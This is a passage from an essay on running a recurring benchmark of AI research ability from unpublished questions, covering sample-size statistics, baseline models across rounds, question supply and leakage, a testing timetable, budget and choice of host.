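A programme that uses each question in only one round needs a steady supply of new ones. The smaller the difference between models it has to detect, the more questions it needs. With ten questions, the number in a First Proof round, it could detect only large differences.

### How many questions are enough

In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems and ProofCouncil solved nine. If we treat the problems as a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) for the true success rate is 40% to 89% for Astra and 60% to 98% for ProofCouncil. Astra's 70% score would give an interval of 56% to 81% on 50 problems and 65% to 75% on 350.

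Both systems attempted the same problems, so we can also compare them problem by problem. Both solved the same six, ProofCouncil alone solved three, and Astra alone solved one. The difference in their scores depends on the four problems that only one system solved. Two equally good systems that disagreed on four problems would split them at least this unevenly 10 times out of 16.

An organiser can calculate in advance how many items would reliably reveal a given gap. If two models have true success rates *p* and *q*, and each gets different items, the number of items per model is

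*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

If both models get the same items, only those that exactly one model gets right help to separate them. If *d* is the share of such items, then

*n* ≈ 7.85 × *d* / (*p* − *q*)²

The constant gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

| True success rates | Different items for each model | Same items, if the models disagree on 30% |
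|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 | 60 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 235 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 940 |

Testing both models on the same items reduces the number of items needed, and the reduction is larger when the models usually succeed and fail together. Detecting a ten-point gap takes 157 items if one model succeeds where the other fails on 20% of them, and 314 if that happens on 40%.

In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) tested two strong models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think, on 100 research-level mathematics questions. They counted a question as solved if at least one of three runs gave the right answer. Both models solved 52 questions, GPT-5.5 Pro alone solved 36, Gemini alone solved 4, and neither solved 8. They disagreed on 40% of the questions, but most of that was unavoidable because their scores were 32 points apart. Models closer in ability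 would probably disagree less.

Results also vary by chance from one run to the next. When the same team ran plain GPT-5.5 20 times on each question, it always solved 27 questions, never solved 25, and solved the other 48 only some of the time. It was right in 52% of all runs but solved 75% of the questions at least once, so an organiser has to fix the number of attempts in advance because the score can depend on it. By a rough calculation from these counts, this variation between runs accounts for a little over a quarter of the statistical noise in a single-run score. Repeated runs can remove that part, but reducing the rest requires more questions.

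### Why rounds do not join into a trend

A higher score in a later round may only mean that the questions were easier. First Proof also changed its page limit and grading between rounds, and conditions varied even within the October round. Jiang and colleagues note that only three of the five systems ran with web search on.

One remedy is to give last year's model the new questions. These scores are invented:

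| | Spring questions | Autumn questions |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 60% | 50% |
| This year's model | Not tested, because the questions are spent | 70% |

The new model scores 20 points higher than the older one when both answer the autumn questions. Their published scores, 70% and 60%, differ by only 10 points because the new model's score came from the autumn round, which was harder. Comparing them on the autumn questions is fair because neither model can have read the answers.

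This works well from one round to the next, but errors build up over a longer series. With 175 shared questions and disagreement on 25% of them, the measured gap between two models has a margin of error of about 7 points. If an organiser adds up four such gaps to compare models from five successive rounds, the margin grows to about 15 points. It is better to keep one old model in every round and compare each new model with it directly. An open-weight model is a good choice because no company can withdraw or change it. The organiser will still have to replace it eventually, because once it fails almost every question, its scores no longer show whether one round was harder than another.

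Another remedy is to keep some questions secret and reuse them in the next round. If 25 questions appear in both rounds, the organiser can compare the old and new models on those 25 without running the old model again. Repeated questions can also reveal a leak. If a new model improves by 10 points on fresh questions but by 40 on repeated ones, it has probably seen some of the repeated questions before.

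Twenty-five repeated questions are too few to measure a small change precisely, and new papers may make a question easier even if nobody leaks it. Repeating questions also makes authors wait longer to publish and requires that no developer keep a copy. I would therefore rely mainly on old models and use the repeated questions as a check for leaks.

### What the known sources can supply

CASP has averaged about 81 targets per two-year round, and at that rate would take almost nine years to collect 350. First Proof used 30 problems in 2026 and would take nearly 12 years at that pace. But neither set out to collect that many, so these rates don't show the limit of what researchers could supply.

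Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might create and answer a few suitable questions a year. If each wrote three, about 120 mathematicians could supply 350 questions a year. The Leipzig project suggests that an organiser could recruit this many, since 49 mathematicians wrote its 100 questions in six weeks without payment. They had to base their questions on published research, but many would have preferred to use their current work.

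Researchers also have older results they never published. Larry Guth's geometry problem in the June round came from an unpublished paper he had worked on as a postdoc. Nobody knows how many such results exist, and a programme could use each only once.

The flow of new papers is far larger. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 in September 2024. October brought a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If 1% of October's authors had agreed to take part and 5% of their papers had yielded a usable question, there would have been 21 questions, or about 250 a year at that rate. The 5% is about the share that passes MathArena's first filter.

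Authors who help to write the questions could raise this yield considerably. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, draws 166 problems from 57 papers, or about three per paper. But, as in the economics forecasts, several questions from one paper are worth less than the same number from different papers. If a programme takes *m* questions from each paper and the results within a paper have a correlation of *r*, then

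effective number of questions = total number / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

With three questions per paper and a correlation of 0.3 between questions from the same paper, 350 questions are equivalent to only about 219 independent ones. Taking one question from each of many papers is therefore better where possible.

On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, which Boboris describes as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. A small group with three finished papers might have to hold one back, which would leave more time to test models on it before it is posted. This effect is probably minor, and the papers held back may be the least interesting.

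### What shrinks the supply

Much of arXiv's growth comes from AI, and a paper written with AI has already passed through at least one AI system. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, and nearly half reported using AI every day. If every paper had four authors, each with an independent 50% chance of using AI daily, only one paper in 16 would have no daily user.

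The other 15 papers could still be useful. Daily use includes specialised programs such as protein predictors, and many chats never mention a result. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* reports that 68% of the scientists it studied, all ChatGPT users, had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. The full study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) finds that scientists working on a specific research question usually supply the idea and ask the AI to refine or evaluate it. At that stage there may be no result to leak. Even a chat that contains the result can't have influenced a model that finished training earlier, so testing models promptly avoids much of the problem.

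Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A programme could collect predictions about some of these before anyone runs the experiments, much as CASP accepts proteins whose structures are not yet solved. However, some of the experiments will be late or never happen.

If the programme excludes results that researchers reached with AI, the remaining results will increasingly be ones that AI could not help with, and scores will fall for the same reason as they do after screening. If it includes them, it partly tests whether a model can repeat what an earlier model did. The organiser should record how much AI contributed to each result and report scores separately for results reached with and without AI.

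AI systems can also solve a question before the test takes place. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open mathematics problems on 6 October 2026, chosen from about 4,000 problems it had tried. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If a mathematician had been saving one of these results for a test, the release would have made it unusable as a fresh question.

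A question can become too easy as models improve, even if nobody publishes its answer. Gilbert's candidate problem for First Proof's June round contained one step that AI models had struggled with in the spring. By the time of the test, OpenAI had announced so many results in combinatorics that Gilbert expected models to manage this step too. The organisers used the problem in an informal public experiment instead.

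People and AI systems solved a quarter of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős within two months, which gives an idea of how fast such losses can occur. At that rate, a programme that held its questions for six weeks would lose about 19% of them. Obscure lemmas attract less attention than Erdős's problems, so the real losses should be smaller, but a short hold is clearly safer.

Questions can also become too easy, as FrontierMath's have. In Leipzig, contributors could submit a question only if at most three of five current models solved it. With a single attempt per question, those models and their predecessors left 41 of the 100 questions unsolved. After repeated runs and tests of two stronger models, only 2 were still unsolved. Enough researchers probably have suitable results to supply 350 questions a year, but it is less certain that enough of those questions will stay difficult.

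### One round from intake to report

Suppose a programme runs two rounds a year, each with 175 short-answer questions and ten proofs. One round could detect a ten-point gap between models that disagree on up to 22% of the short-answer questions. Combining both rounds' 350 short-answer questions would raise that limit to 44%. The timetable below is adapted from the third round of First Proof, which collected problems in August and September, tested the systems in early October and published on 14 October.

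1. By 1 July, the operator has enough money for the next two years. It appoints a custodian, a separate body that holds the questions and answers, so that the people who deal with AI companies can't see them early.
2. In August, researchers say whether they are interested, and the operator obtains consent from every author and any employer or funder with rights to the result.
3. By 10 September, authors submit the final questions, answers and grading rules. The custodian publishes a hash of each answer.
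4. Until the end of September, outside specialists check the answers and compare them with the nearest published work. The operator tries the questions on an open-weight model on its own computers, but only to find unclear wording and not to remove easy questions.
5. From 1 to 5 October, the operator tests every system under the same rules on tools, time and number of attempts. Two of the systems are older models that serve as baselines. Once the last system has answered, authors may publish.
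6. In the next two weeks, a program grades the short answers and referees grade the proofs without knowing which system wrote them.
7. On 1 November, the operator releases the questions, answers and scores, except for the few questions it will repeat.

Authors who submit on the last day have to keep their results unpublished for less than four weeks. Those who agree to have their question repeated have to wait until the next round, six months later.

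The grading stage also needs a procedure for wrong answer keys. In Leipzig, an AI-assisted review flagged 16 possible mathematical issues, and the organisers removed three questions. During later tests, authors corrected three answers to match GPT-5.5 Pro's and changed a fourth. Checking only the questions that models fail would bias the scores upwards, because a correction could only turn a failure into a success. The operator should also re-check a random sample of the answers it marked as correct.

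The public report should give each system's score with its margin of error, the baselines' scores, and how many questions the operator discarded and why. If the gap between two systems is too small to measure reliably, the report should call it a tie. Government institutes may also need results for models that companies have not released. The operator could test those models in the same week, send the results to the institutes, and publish them when the company releases the model or after six months, whichever comes first.

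### A yearly budget

These estimates are for two rounds with six systems, including the two baselines. The programme accepts 420 short-answer questions so that 350 remain after leaks, errors and withdrawals. At one question per paper, it would need 420 papers, which is 1% of the number arXiv received in October. The estimates assume that an expert costs $500 a day, and the figures for travel, staff and legal work are also assumptions.

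| Cost | Basis | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking 420 short-answer questions | About $830 each, as for SciPredict | $349,000 |
| Checking 40 candidate proofs | One expert day each | $20,000 |
| Grading 120 AI proofs | 1.5 expert days each, as for First Proof | $90,000 |
| Referees' travel | 90 trips at $1,500 | $135,000 |
| Human answers for comparison | Three specialists per question, half an hour each | $33,000 |
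| Running the systems | $2,000 per system for ten proofs; $3.60 per short answer, with five runs each | $62,000 |
| Staff | Five people at $150,000 | $750,000 |
| Legal work, security and outside audit | Assumed | $100,000 |
| Total | | About $1.5 million |

Staff account for almost half the total cost, while running the AI systems accounts for only 4%. Without staff and legal costs, each proof problem costs about $13,000 and each short-answer question about $1,200. Because authors already know their own study, they could probably write a question about it for less than SciPredict paid.

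Finding referees may be harder than paying them. Grading 60 AI proofs per round would take 45 referees two days each. First Proof used about 30 referees, and Abouzaid and colleagues needed several rounds of invitations to find three for each problem. A programme with 350 proof problems a year would need 3,150 expert days, or more than 1,500 mathematicians giving two days each. Because the supply of referees limits how many proofs can be graded, proofs can show what the strongest systems do well or badly, but precise comparisons require short-answer questions.

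No single source of money is ideal. The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences sponsors CASP. Schmidt Sciences supported Epoch AI's open problems, and Epoch AI also sells access to its verifiers. The Max Planck Institute in Leipzig paid for travel and the use of AI models. For a standing programme, foundations or governments could cover the staff and legal work, about $850,000, so that the programme survives if a company withdraws. Four developers could cover the rest by paying about $170,000 each in advance, regardless of how their models score.

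The programme would also have to decide whether to pay the authors. Gilbert recalls that First Proof's contributors debated this. Mathematicians tend to regard problems as belonging to the community, but these are very valuable to AI companies. A fixed fee for every accepted question would be fair, but a bonus for questions that models get wrong would encourage authors to submit obscure or badly worded ones.

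### Three possible hosts

| | Non-profit | Conference or journal | Government AI institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unpublished results | Has to ask authors one by one | Already receives them, but in few fields | Has to ask authors, and some may distrust a government |
| Access to unreleased models | Depends on each company | Unlikely | Best, especially if it has legal powers |
| Main conflict of interest | Donations from tested companies | Sponsors, and pressure on authors under review | Political pressure, and an interest in its own country's companies |
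| Likely continuity | Depends on renewed grants | Good, but organisers change often | Good until a government changes its priorities |
| Publication | Can commit to publishing everything | Can commit to publishing everything | May have to keep some results secret |

A non-profit seems the best operator because it can work across many fields, publish its results and keep the test separate from peer review. First Proof has shown that a non-profit can run a round in about ten weeks. A non-profit's main weakness is its limited access to the strongest models. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play* warns that outside evaluators already face significant limits on access, and that rising security requirements will tighten them.

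Conferences and government institutes could help without being in charge of the test. A conference could offer the opt-in described earlier. A government institute could negotiate access to unreleased models and run them on the custodian's questions in its own secure facility. It would need to agree in advance that the non-profit chooses the questions and publishes the scores, because otherwise a government could suppress a result that embarrassed it or a company it favoured.
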